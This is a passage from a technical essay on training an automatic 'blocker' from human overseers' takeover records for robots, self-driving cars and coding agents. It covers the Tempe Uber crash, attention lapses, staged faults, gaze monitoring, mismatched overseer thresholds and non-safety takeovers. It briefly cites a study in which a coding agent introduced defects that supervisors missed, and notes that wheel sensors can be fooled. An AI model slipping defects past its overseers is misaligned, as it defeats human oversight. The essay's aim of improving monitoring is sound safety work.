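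If a computer had stored ten labelled moments a second, the record would include a takeover, but one that came far too late. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on, the pedestrian was where an attentive driver would normally look. All 39 moments between the curve and the takeover would be labelled "safe". Starting the danger label two seconds earlier would correct the last 20 of them. However, the NTSB calculated that the car could have stopped in time only if full braking began at least 2.0 seconds before impact, so the corrected label would begin at about the last moment when stopping was still possible. Braking later might still have helped, since in Volvo's simulations, automatic braking from 1.4 seconds before impact let the pedestrian get clear in 17 of 20 variations.

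A fatal crash gives engineers a reason to examine the record, but the rest of the trip would have entered the training set unnoticed. The operator looked down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes in which the car was moving on public roads, which would have produced about 6,400 "safe" labels while she wasn't watching the road. Her longest glance down lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred on an earlier lap, on the same stretch of road as the crash. If someone had stepped into the road then and jumped out of the way in time, the labels would have been the same.

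The NTSB calls the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, so she was used to nothing going wrong. But her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, which is more deliberate than a wandering mind. Other operators also broke Uber's phone policy. The company rarely checked the video from its in-car cameras, but it still caught 18 operators violating the policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

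### Breaks, second observers and cameras

Breaks have the longest record of evidence of any remedy. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline in detection, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Uber used to allow operators ten hours of driving, with a break after at most four and a half. After the crash in Tempe, it limited them to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a compulsory break after two. Two hours is still long compared with the half hour after which detection declined in Mackworth's experiments. Neither limit would have mattered in Tempe, where the operator had been driving for about 45 minutes and the NTSB ruled out fatigue.

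A second observer would help a great deal if the two people missed dangers independently. If each missed 30%, together they would miss only 9%. But two people who have watched the same reliable machine for months are likely to relax together, and the same dangers may be hard for both to see. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which it did not.

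Uber had removed the second person from its cars about five months before the crash, and put one back when testing resumed. The NTSB concluded that the change took away a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do. That conclusion is a judgement about one company and doesn't measure how many dangers a second person catches.

Cameras can show when an overseer isn't looking. Uber's new system sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. The same signal could go into the training set. This is essential with several robots, because an overseer who is watching one robot provides no evidence about the others. To learn what draws an operator's attention, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, recorded the gaze of people who watched two robots through six video feeds, and matched it to what each robot was doing. The same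 record would show which of a robot's "safe" labels were recorded while nobody was watching it.

Looking at a danger doesn't guarantee noticing it. Becker and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they searched for rare letters. In the ordinary condition, people missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at the target in about 18% of target trials, and in about 14% they looked straight at it and still missed it. A gaze log would therefore have explained a little over half of the misses. The monitor for safety drivers in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) also doesn't cover fatigue or drowsiness. Sensors that check for hands on the steering wheel are weaker still, because drivers can fool them by hanging an object on the wheel, as *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes.

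Asking overseers whether they were paying attention is not a reliable way to detect lapses. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects without visible signs of failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident.

### Staged faults as a test of attention

The staged faults that measure an overseer's delay can also show how many dangers the overseer misses. Many countries require such a test in airport security. Software inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, tells the screener immediately if they spot it, and keeps a score. Screeners whose monthly score is too low must take more training.

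For a blocker, the score estimates the detection rate, which can't be calculated from the log. A precise estimate requires many faults. If an overseer catches 14 of 20, the estimate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. Pooling similar overseers, or several weeks of one overseer's work, narrows the range but hides differences between the overseers or weeks.

Staged faults teach overseers to expect failures, so they raise the detection rate as well as measuring it. Becker and colleagues had people search for the letters T and O, each present in 10% of ordinary trials, then mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. In an experiment with 81 people, the detection rate in ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that appeared in most of the extra trials. The extra trials helped even when people received no feedback, which suggests that the improvement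 came from how often targets seemed to occur.

This improves the labels, since overseers catch more real dangers during the test. But a detection rate measured then will be too high for shifts without staged faults, including all those before the test. For the overseer who sees a reversing van every three days, one staged fault a day would make dangers seem four times as common. The engineer should therefore keep staging faults at a steady rate for as long as labels are collected, so that the detection rate and the labels come from the same conditions.

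A second problem is harder to fix. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, the extra trials did not improve detection of a letter that never appeared in them. If an engineer stages only drifts, the overseer will watch for drifts, and the engineer will learn little from the measured rate about how well the overseer notices reversing vans. The staged faults need to cover the dangers that matter, but nobody can stage a danger they haven't thought of. Becker and colleagues suggest that a varied set of examples might improve detection across a category, such as weapons, but they haven't tested this.

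More staged faults may also make overseers take over more often when nothing is wrong. Wolfe and co-authors tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection. These bursts also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their participants searched for a T among Ls, which is less ambiguous than judging whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb.

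### Giving doubtful "safe" labels less weight

Once an engineer knows when the overseer was watching, the simplest step is to leave out "safe" labels from moments when nobody was. This removes false "safe" labels and loses little useful data, because quiet moments are plentiful. Moments later found to be dangerous, such as the seconds before the Tempe crash, should instead get the label "dangerous".

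For periods of poor but not zero attention, the engineer can multiply each "safe" label's contribution to the training loss by the detection rate at the time. In the delivery robot example, the one missed van in the first month then counts as 0.9 of a label, and the 54 missed later count as 0.4 each. The score for vans becomes

45 / (45 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × 54) = 0.67

instead of 0.45, while the score for drifts barely changes, from 0.90 to 0.91. The method of rewriting the loss that Natarajan and colleagues proposed would raise both scores to 1.0 if the detection rates were exactly right. But it does so by dividing by those rates, so a small error in a low rate has a large effect.

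Weighting helps only because the overseer's attention changed between the two periods. If the overseer had caught 40% of dangers throughout, a lower cut-off would have worked as well. The weights also raise the scores of harmless situations. If people intervene needlessly in a situation 1% of the time, a weight of 0.4 raises its score from 0.01 to 0.025, so a blocker with a very low cut-off may stop the system more often.

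To set the weights, the engineer needs a log of the time since the overseer's shift began and since their last break. The engineer can then group the staged faults by these times and calculate a detection rate for each group. The time since the last real danger is also worth recording, because overseers miss more dangers when dangers are rare.

Time on shift can also be an input to the blocker during training. The network can then learn that people intervene less in the third hour than in the first. In deployment, the engineer sets this input to the first few minutes of a shift, so that the score estimates what a fresh overseer would have done. This works only if fresh overseers have seen the same situations as tired ones. If every shift starts in the afternoon and ends at night, the training data has no examples of fresh overseers watching a dark road, and the network has to extrapolate.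 Staggering the start times would provide those examples.

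## Combining labels from overseers with different thresholds

Pooling labels from overseers with different thresholds can make the blocker rank dangers in the wrong order, even if every overseer watches closely. This does more harm than a compromise between their thresholds would. The same overseer may also be stricter one month than the next.

### A boundary of perceived safety

McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, assume that people predict collisions from a mental picture of how a robot moves. The picture may be wrong. Someone who underestimates how fast the robot turns will expect it to hit obstacles it could easily avoid, and will intervene early.

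The model gives every state *x* a value *V*(*x*), which is in effect the smallest clearance the robot will have if it steers away from the obstacle as hard as it can from now on. The overseer judges this from the mental picture and intervenes when the value falls to a personal margin μ. People don't judge or react precisely, so the values at which they intervene scatter around μ in a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ. Given *n* intervention points, the most likely margin and scatter are the mean and variance of the values:

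μ = (1/*n*) Σ *V*(*xⱼ*)

σ² = (1/*n*) Σ (*V*(*xⱼ*) − μ)²

If someone intervenes four times, at clearances of 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2 metres, then μ is 1.6 metres, σ² is 0.2 and σ is about 0.45 metres.

These values depend on the mental picture, which nobody can observe. McPherson and colleagues therefore prepared a set of candidate pictures that differed in how fast the robot could turn, calculated μ and σ under each, and kept the one that made the observed interventions most likely. If the scatter is normally distributed, this is always the candidate with the smallest σ, under which the person looks most consistent.

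They recruited 12 people for a test with simulated vehicles and analysed the results of 11. Each participant first drove a vehicle for a minute, then watched vehicles head towards obstacles and chose when to intervene. This gave 440 intervention points. Finally, the participants supervised teams of vehicles that detected each obstacle only 80% of the time, and had to remove any obstacle the vehicles missed. Removing one that the vehicles had already detected counted as a needless intervention.

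When the vehicles turned away only at the last safe moment, participants made 12.54 needless interventions per trial. When the vehicles turned at the participant's own fitted boundary, the number fell to 7.31 (p = 0.0328). This was 58% of the original rate, compared with the 55% the model had predicted. However, the study excluded anyone whose fitted boundary was less cautious than the vehicles' true limits, whereas real takeover records also include overseers who intervene too late.

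McPherson and colleagues used the boundary to decide when a vehicle should turn, but a blocker could use it to decide when to stop it. A boundary at μ is then a poor choice because it left 220 of the 440 intervention points inside the "safe" set, so the blocker would let the robot go further than the overseer did in half of all cases. McPherson and colleagues suggest μ + 2σ, which should cover over 97% of the points. In the example with four interventions, this moves the boundary from 1.6 to 2.5 metres, and the robot will stop more often when it could have passed safely.

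### Differences between people and over time

The 11 participants had different boundaries. Three had boundaries close to the vehicles' true limits, and three had boundaries like those around an obstacle twice the size. The other five preferred the vehicle to start turning early and gradually, so their boundaries differed in shape as well as in distance.

Experience changes the threshold too. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people the same four recordings of a robot exploring tunnels and let each person intervene once per recording. The 11 novices intervened earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience and the 5 experts, who knew that the robot often frees itself and gave it time to do so. The analysis treats each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, so the evidence is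 weaker than the reported significance suggests. In most of the failures, the robot got stuck, which is more a loss of progress than a safety problem.

Novices intervened early, but the robot explored about as much ground after their help as it did alone. It explored more after help from the more experienced groups. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices gave themselves 7.0 out of 10 and experts 6.8, so weighting labels by stated confidence would not favour the experts.

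An overseer's threshold can also drift as dangers become rare. The experiments on long shifts mostly found that people come to demand stronger evidence. But *When experience does not promote expertise* describes the opposite result from Levari and co-authors, whose participants began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rare. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, the direction can depend on whether people learn after each judgement if they were right. An overseer of a robot that has become very safe may therefore start to ignore mild dangers or to see danger in harmless wobbles, and the engineer can't tell which without testing.

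### Five metres and two metres

For example, two overseers might each watch a robot drive towards an obstacle 100 times. The strict one always takes over at 5 metres and the lenient one at 2 metres. The software stores one label per metre. Each approach ends when the overseer takes over, so all labels for autonomous driving at 4 or 3 metres come from the lenient overseer, who lets the robot continue.

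| Distance | Autonomous moments | Takeovers | Blocker's score from takeovers | Score if both people judge every moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 m | 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 m | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 m | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 m | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The blocker learns that a distance of 5 metres is more dangerous than 3. With a cut-off of 0.3, it stops a robot that approaches from far away, so it would pass an ordinary test. But if the robot comes round a corner and first meets the obstacle at 4 metres, the blocker lets it drive on to 2 metres. Moving both danger labels back by a metre would still leave a gap at 4 metres.

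The two overseers agree that closer is worse, and their shifts may begin with identical situations. Pooling their labels still fails because takeovers change which situations each person goes on to watch. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* describes a similar effect, in which unmeasured differences between individuals make a group's death rate rise more slowly with age because the frailest die first and leave a hardier group. In the takeover log, the strict overseers drop out first and leave the lenient ones.

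If a robot approaches in a straight line at a steady speed, an engineer can correct the log by assuming that anyone who took over at 5 metres would also have taken over at 4, 3 and 2. Adding those labels produces the last column of the table. The assumption can be wrong when speed varies, because a slow robot 3 metres away may be safer than a fast one 5 metres away.

The scores in the last column are in the right order, but they don't determine where the robot should stop. A cut-off of 0.4 stops it at 5 metres and a cut-off of 0.6 at 2, so whoever chooses the cut-off also chooses which overseer's threshold applies, perhaps without knowing it. The threshold also depends on how many labels each overseer supplies. If the strict overseer supplies only a fifth of them, the scores between 5 and 3 metres fall to 0.2, and a cut-off of 0.4 then gives the lenient overseer's threshold. The very low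 cut-off that Saunders and colleagues favoured would usually give the strictest overseer's threshold.

Fitting one normal distribution to both people's takeovers doesn't help either. The mean is 3.5 metres, a distance at which neither would take over, and σ is 1.5 metres. This puts the cautious boundary, μ + 2σ, at 6.5 metres, well beyond the strict overseer's threshold.

*HAIM-DRL* (2024) describes a method in which a human expert guards a driving agent as it learns. It argues that differences in takeover timing don't endanger training as long as every expert meets certain conditions, just as pupils learn to drive safely from instructors with different styles. That is plausible for the safety of the training run, which depends on whoever is supervising at the time. But the analogy doesn't extend to a blocker trained on pooled labels, because a pupil knows which instructor is speaking and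 the blocker has no information about which overseer gave each label.

Only the lenient overseer's record shows what the robot does at 3 metres when nobody intervenes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) studies the general problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. An outcome that is unknown under one decision-maker might have been observed under another. If the engineer assigns shifts at random and the robot nearly always stops by itself at 3 metres on the lenient overseer's shifts, most of the strict overseer's takeovers were probably unnecessary.

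When every overseer takes over in a situation, nobody observes what would have happened without the takeover. For such cases, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose adding labels based on the experts' consistent decisions. This is sensible when every overseer takes over half a metre from a wall, but it also preserves any mistake that all the experts share.

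### How far overseers agree

The share of moments on which two people agree is misleading when danger is rare. In *Depth-Weighted Detection of Behaviours of Risk in People with Dementia using Cameras* (2024), two research assistants marked episodes of agitation on video, one finding 305 and the other 383. They agreed on 99% of the timestamps, but Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.48. Its formula is

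kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each flag 1% of moments at random, they agree 98.02% of the time. If two people with the same flag rates actually agree 99% of the time, their kappa is (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49.

The same study shows how a rule for merging labels can set a threshold. The researchers kept an episode if either assistant had marked it, which meant using the more inclusive judgement. When both assistants had marked an episode but at different times, the researchers kept only the overlap, which began at the later of the two start times. If used for a blocker, this rule would err towards labelling a danger but also towards marking its start late.

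In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) asked three engineers about 204 events in recorded traffic in which a simulated emergency brake would have acted. All three gave the same answer on a five-point scale in 69% to 73% of events, depending on the question. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that works for several raters, ranged from 0.64 to 0.71, around the lower limit of what researchers usually accept. The engineers saw only a bird's-eye replay, which may have added to their disagreement.

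Results for AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer vary much more. In Modgil's *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators used the same written criteria to judge 56 actions of a coding agent. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, but no action was flagged by all three. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.047, barely above chance. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), two annotators reached a kappa of 0.967 on 60 runs, and one of them reached 0.90 with a rule-based program that played the overseer.

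Much of the gap probably arises because the second study measured agreement on whether a run needed an intervention, while Modgil measured agreement on which action needed it. People may agree that a run went wrong but disagree about when to step in, and a blocker needs the timing. But Modgil's result comes from a single run, so the true level of agreement on timing could be much higher. Small errors also have large effects in samples this small. In another test in *Human Interventions as Labels*, correcting three mistyped answers out of 60 raised kappa from 0.791 to 0.921.

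### Shared criteria and shared clips

Written criteria should first define "needed". Betschinske and Peters found three meanings in the literature: that the user would want an intervention, that the situation is objectively risky, or that a collision would otherwise happen. If a car passes a cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare, no intervention was needed by the third meaning, but many passengers would have wanted one. This ambiguity accounts for some of the disagreement in their study. They also classified the events with a program that checked only whether a collision would have occurred. In 15 of the 168 events where it found no collision, at least one engineer was neutral or disagreed, and all 15 involved a close pass.

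Criteria can prevent gross misunderstandings. One of Modgil's annotators at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions, apparently because they thought the task was to name the type of each step. A clearer brief, which stressed that interventions should be rare, fixed this. But Modgil reports low agreement even after this correction, so a good brief isn't enough to make annotators agree.

In a calibration session, the overseers judge the same clips separately, then compare answers and explain the ones that differ. The engineer rewrites the criteria that proved ambiguous, and everyone judges new clips. If agreement stops improving after repeated rounds, the remaining differences are unlikely to come from misunderstandings. The engineer should keep the answers from before each discussion, because people may change theirs to match those of the most senior or most talkative person.

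Overlapping review also fills the gap in labels at 3 metres. The strict overseer always takes over before a robot gets that far, but they can watch a clip that stops with the robot at 3 metres and say whether they would have intervened by then. A reviewer at a desk has more time to think than an overseer on duty, so reviews are better for comparing overseers' standards than for predicting what they would do live.

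### A threshold for each person

With enough labels per person, an engineer can separate the danger of a situation from the strictness of the overseer. One way is to train a network to give each situation *x* a danger score *D*(*x*) that all overseers share, while overseer *i* has a threshold *θᵢ* and a scatter *σᵢ*:

P(overseer *i* intervenes at *x*) = Φ((*D*(*x*) − *θᵢ*) / *σᵢ*)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when the danger equals the threshold and 0.84 when the danger is one σ above it. After training, the engineer can discard the overseers' individual thresholds and explicitly choose one threshold for the blocker.

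This model alone doesn't solve the problem of the two overseers. The lenient overseer's takeovers show that 2 metres is worse than 3, and the strict overseer's show that 5 is worse than 6. No label compares 3 metres with 5, so the network may still score them in the wrong order. It also needs clips labelled by both overseers or a built-in assumption about what makes situations dangerous. McPherson and colleagues' model has such an assumption, because its values come from the physics of the robot's motion.

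To make automated lane changes comfortable, So and Wang (2024), in *Accelerating the Evolution of Personalized Automated Lane Change through Lesson Learning*, use each driver's takeovers to fit the boundaries of the zone that feels safe to that driver. But a single fixed threshold may describe a driver badly. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites recordings in which drivers consistently intervened in a few curves on their commute but not in similar ones.

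Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, tested personal thresholds more directly. Sixteen people drove through simulated construction zones, reported their trust, perceived risk and workload, and switched the automation on and off as they liked. With thresholds fitted to each person, the model predicted whether the automation was on or off with more than 80% accuracy for 13 of them, but for three of those 13 it just predicted that nothing would change. Jeevanandam and Jain then refitted the model for the seven people it had fitted best, using the first half of each drive, and tested it on the second half. Its accuracy exceeded 80% for only four of them. A few minutes of data may be too little, or people's thresholds may change within a single drive.

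### Estimating who is wrong

The simplest way to combine several people's judgments of the same clips is a majority vote. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 can do better because it estimates how often each person errs, without knowing any of the right answers. It starts by treating the share of people who flagged a clip as the probability that the clip was dangerous. It uses these probabilities to estimate each person's miss rate and false alarm rate. It then recalculates the probability for every clip, giving more weight to people with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

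For example, let 10% of clips be dangerous. Ana and Ben each flag 60% of dangerous clips and 20% of safe ones, while Chloe flags 70% of dangerous clips and only 1% of safe ones. If Chloe alone flags a clip, the odds that it is dangerous are

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.4 / 0.8) × (0.4 / 0.8) × (0.7 / 0.01) = 1.94

which is a probability of 66%. If Ana and Ben flag it and Chloe doesn't, the probability is 23%. A majority vote would get both clips the wrong way round.

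In the review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), majority votes were wrong in 35%, 21% and 10% of cases on three real datasets, and methods that estimate each annotator's errors did much better. But multiplying the odds to combine labels assumes that people's errors are independent. If three overseers all overlook cables on the floor, their agreement makes the software more confident in the wrong label. The method also assumes that each clip has one right answer. If two strict overseers work with a lenient one, it will probably count the lenient one's disagreements as missed dangers, even when that person saw everything and judged the risk acceptable.

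Some of a person's misses are systematic. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) describes an experiment in a mock kitchen where people couldn't see the location of the salt and sugar. A model that estimated both blind spots and random slips identified the two hidden items from people's mistakes. A version with a fixed rate of slips did very poorly because it misclassified ordinary slips as further blind spots. An engineer therefore has to estimate an overseer's blind spots and rate of random slips together.

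### When the agent sees less than the overseer

Even a single, consistent overseer can produce conflicting labels. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) considers an agent whose simulator had no ambulances. On a real road, the agent can't distinguish a street with an ambulance from one without. If an overseer corrects it only when there is an ambulance, the agent receives both labels for what looks like the same situation.

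Ramakrishnan and colleagues call such a situation a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations behind it. One correction therefore proves a blind spot, but no number of passes without a correction can rule one out. They built this rule into Dawid and Skene's method, trained a classifier on the resulting labels, and chose its cut-off so that it flagged as many blind spots as they expected from the training data. The rule assumes that nobody corrects the agent needlessly, so with real overseers, one nervous person could cause most of the road to be labelled as blind spots.

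The overseers in their tests were programs, so strictness was easy to vary. In one test, the agent played a game where it had to catch good fruit and avoid bad fruit. The researchers measured the classifier by its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On situations it hadn't seen, the classifier scored 0.99 when a strict overseer had judged randomly chosen moments, but 0.46 when the same overseer had corrected the agent during play. For a lenient overseer, the scores were 0.70 and 0.52. These results support reviewing random clips, because corrections made during play cover only the situations the agent and its overseer reach.

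In a second game, the agent asked for help whenever the classifier flagged a blind spot. When the classifier was trained on the lenient overseer's corrections, this prevented many serious errors but far from all of them. The agent asked in 14% of steps and scored −125 on average, compared with −316 when it never asked and about 13 when it always asked.

### Why people hold back

Thresholds also depend on how much trouble it is to intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, include this in a probit model, a standard way to turn a difference in value into the probability of a choice. If *Q* measures how well things will turn out after an action, then

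P(intervene) = Φ(*Q*(the person's action) − average *Q*(actions the person expects of the robot) − *c*)

The constant *c* is the effort of intervening. If the person's own action is better by 2 units, the probability that they intervene is 84% when *c* is 1 and 16% when *c* is 3. The same overseer may therefore label the same danger differently with a clumsy remote control than with a good one.

*MILE* trains one network to act as the person would and another to represent what the person expects of the robot. It adjusts both until the formula matches when people intervened, so moments without an intervention also count as evidence, as in Spencer and colleagues' method. In a study with ten people and a robot arm that had to put a block through a hole, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network. Korkmaz and Bıyık note that the model considers only the current moment,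 so it can't represent an overseer who waits to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that people know what the robot will do, whereas McPherson and colleagues model people who are mistaken about this.

An engineer could fit a separate *c* for each overseer, though Korkmaz and Bıyık set it by hand for each task. Ideally, the engineer would set *c* to zero for a blocker, because blocking takes no effort. But *c* also reflects the person's tolerance of risk. Someone with a high *c* may find the controls awkward or may not mind a scratched table. Testing the same people with an easy control and an awkward one would show how much of *c* comes from effort.

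### Error or a difference in values

Some disagreements between overseers come from mistakes about facts. For example, the novices in Jiang and colleagues' study could learn from a few recordings that the robot usually frees itself. Other disagreements remain even when overseers agree on the facts. Two overseers may both think a robot has a 5% chance of scraping a parked car but disagree about whether to stop it.

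To distinguish these cases, the engineer can ask reviewers how likely harm is in each clip and whether they would intervene. Differences in their probability estimates are errors that outcomes can eventually correct. If two reviewers give the same probability but make different decisions, no further data will show which of them is right. Dawid and Skene's method would still treat one of them as inaccurate. Modgil prefers to keep the share of annotators who would intervene as the label. That preserves the disagreement, but the blocker must still either stop the robot or let it continue, so someone has to choose the share at which it stops the robot.

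Overseers and engineers are poorly placed to make that choice alone, because the overseer has to make the effort of intervening and the engineer has to answer for a robot that keeps stopping, while the harm may fall on a passer-by whom nobody consulted. It would be better if whoever is accountable for the system set the acceptable chance of harm after hearing from the people exposed to it. The engineer could then look for the cut-off that meets it.

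It is also unclear whether people want personal boundaries. McPherson and colleagues also tested vehicles that treated every obstacle as twice its real size. Needless interventions fell to 4.68 per trial, which was not significantly different from the 7.31 with personal boundaries, and participants showed no preference between the two. The study had only 11 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest preference, and wide detours have little downside in a game. Personal boundaries make the most sense when they affect only comfort. A passenger who likes wide margins can have them without endangering anyone, but a blocker that protects pedestrians needs a minimum margin that no passenger can reduce.

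## Separating safety interventions from interventions made for other reasons

Two overseers with the same threshold for danger can still leave different records, because people also intervene when they see no danger. An ordinary log has the same entry for a driver who swerves around a child and one who takes the wheel to find a parking space. Interventions made for reasons other than safety cluster in particular situations, so no cut-off can remove them, and the engineer has to find out why each overseer acted.

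### What a blocker learns from harmless takeovers

| Reason | Example | What the blocker learns to treat as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | A robot arm hovers over a cup, and the operator finishes the job | Hesitation |
| Discomfort | A driver dislikes sharp but safe braking | Firm braking |
| Courtesy | A driver stops to let another car out of a side road | Passing road users who are waiting |
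| Navigation | The car is about to miss the driver's exit | The lane beside the exit |
| Test plans | Every test run ends at the depot gate | Approaching the gate |
| Curiosity | A driver wants to feel how the handover works | Little, if the moments are random |
| Distrust | Drivers take over at every roundabout after a software update | Roundabouts |

Takeovers for slow progress and discomfort can do the most harm because they train the blocker to stop cautious behavior. A delivery robot that slows down because it can't predict whether a pedestrian will cross looks much like one that is stuck. If the blocker stops it, the robot makes even less progress, so the blocker's score stays high and the robot can't set off again without help. A blocker that has learned from discomfort takeovers to stop sharp braking could cause a collision that the braking would have prevented.

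Discomfort, courtesy and distrust all lead to takeovers on busy streets. A blocker trained on these takeovers may score such streets as dangerous even if the car drives well there. If the company then keeps its cars away from busy streets, it collects no new data that could correct the scores.

An overseer who is curious whether the robot will manage may let it continue past the point where they would normally step in, so the danger label starts late. When an overseer takes over out of distrust, the distrust may be justified or may come from misjudging what the robot can do, and the log doesn't record which.

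Some motives are easy to classify, such as being in a hurry, which led some Tesla drivers in Nordhoff and De Winter's study to take over. The motive of the driver who took over in corners is harder to classify, because the driver may have only felt uncomfortable or may have noticed a real weakness in the car's steering.

### Robots that lose ground

*Q-OIL* measured how slow progress affects interventions. Eight participants who were familiar with controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated arm as it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. They watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps, and the participants controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps.

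To judge these steps, the researchers trained an expert policy for each task and estimated the value *V* of every state. If the expert needs *d* more steps to finish, the value is roughly

*V* = 0.99^*d*

A state 10 steps from the goal is worth 0.90, and one 50 steps away is worth 0.61. Progress is the current value minus the value *k* steps earlier. Progress was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant and every task, but the quality of the robot's latest action barely differed.

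The researchers turned this into a simulated overseer, the progress-aware model. It intervenes with one probability if progress over the last *k* steps is below a limit δ, and with another probability otherwise. They tried many combinations of *k* and δ and kept the one that best predicted when people had intervened, which was *k* = 9 and δ = −0.158.

The limit is negative, so a robot that stands still, with a progress of zero, doesn't reach it. The robot has to move further from the goal. For example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.64 means that it has gone from 22 steps away to 44, which could happen if it drops the object. The paper describes people as intervening when progress stalls, but in the fitted model they intervene when the robot loses progress.

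On data kept out of the fitting, the progress-aware model did better than two alternatives:

| Simulated overseer | Share of its interventions that matched a person's | Share of people's interventions it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenes at random, as often as people do | 8% | 8% |
| Intervenes after a bad action | 11% | 45% |
| Progress-aware model | 18% | 61% |

Progress is the best predictor of the three, but people let the robot continue in more than four in five of the moments when the model intervened. Single bad actions also predict interventions somewhat better than chance, so they seem to matter too.

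A simulated overseer is useful to researchers if it shows which learning methods would work best with real people. To test this, four participants supervised six methods on two of the tasks, for 48 runs in total. The researchers ranked the methods by their final success rate, repeated the ranking with each simulated overseer, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

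Here *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks and *n* is the number of methods. The progress-aware model reproduced the human ranking exactly, giving ρ = 1. The model that reacts to bad actions was too favourable to HG-DAgger.

Six methods can be ordered in 720 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck. But this is only one ranking, and two of the six methods are versions of the same algorithm. The match supports using the model to compare learning methods, a task that doesn't require the model to explain why a particular person intervened.

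The researchers used these findings to design a learning method that gives the robot a small bonus for steps under human control, so that it explores where people steered. The method keeps this bonus from spreading to the steps that led to the takeover. In their experiments, the method raised success rates by 10–50% with about 30% less human effort than the methods they compared it with.

### Takeovers that moved the task backwards

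Checking whether the overseer's steering improved matters would fail to identify justified takeovers, as the *Q-OIL* data show. The researchers scored each stretch of human control by the number of steps it saved per step taken. Steering at the expert's pace scores 1. If a person takes control 40 steps from the goal and steers for 10 steps, ending 35 steps away scores 0.5, and ending 43 steps away scores −0.3.

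People were slower than the expert in 83.0% of these stretches and moved the task backwards in 30.1%. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. A rule that accepted only helpful takeovers would therefore reject nearly a third of all takeovers, including some where the robot was failing and the person struggled to correct the problem.

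Some of these setbacks may be differences in approach. The researchers note that a person may prepare to grasp an object from the right when the trained policy tends to approach from the left. The expert's value function could then score the person's movement as a setback even if the grasp would have worked. The controls also allowed only four kinds of movement, which may have made some corrections clumsy.

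### What the participants were told to do

*Q-OIL* reports that researchers introduced participants to the intervention protocol, and that participants then intervened when they judged the robot's behaviour "unsuccessful or making insufficient progress". The protocol therefore partly explains the link between interventions and poor progress. Nobody could get hurt and nothing could break in the simulation, so participants had no safety reason to intervene.

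The protocol doesn't fully explain why the preceding steps predicted interventions better than a single action did, since a single bad action could also have looked unsuccessful. People probably respond to recent history, and not just the current moment, in other settings too. But the study can't show how often people would intervene on a stalled robot if they were told to prevent harm.

An experiment could test whether instructions or habit lead overseers to take over when a robot falls behind on its task. Two groups would supervise the same robot, one told to keep it productive and the other told to prevent damage. If the second group also took over whenever the robot fell behind, instructions alone would not keep such takeovers out of the labels. Until someone runs this test, engineers should store the overseers' instructions with the log and avoid pooling records made under different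 instructions.

### Causes in California's disengagement reports

Self-driving car companies' reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) are a large public source of stated reasons for takeovers. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on the state's roads in the year to November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

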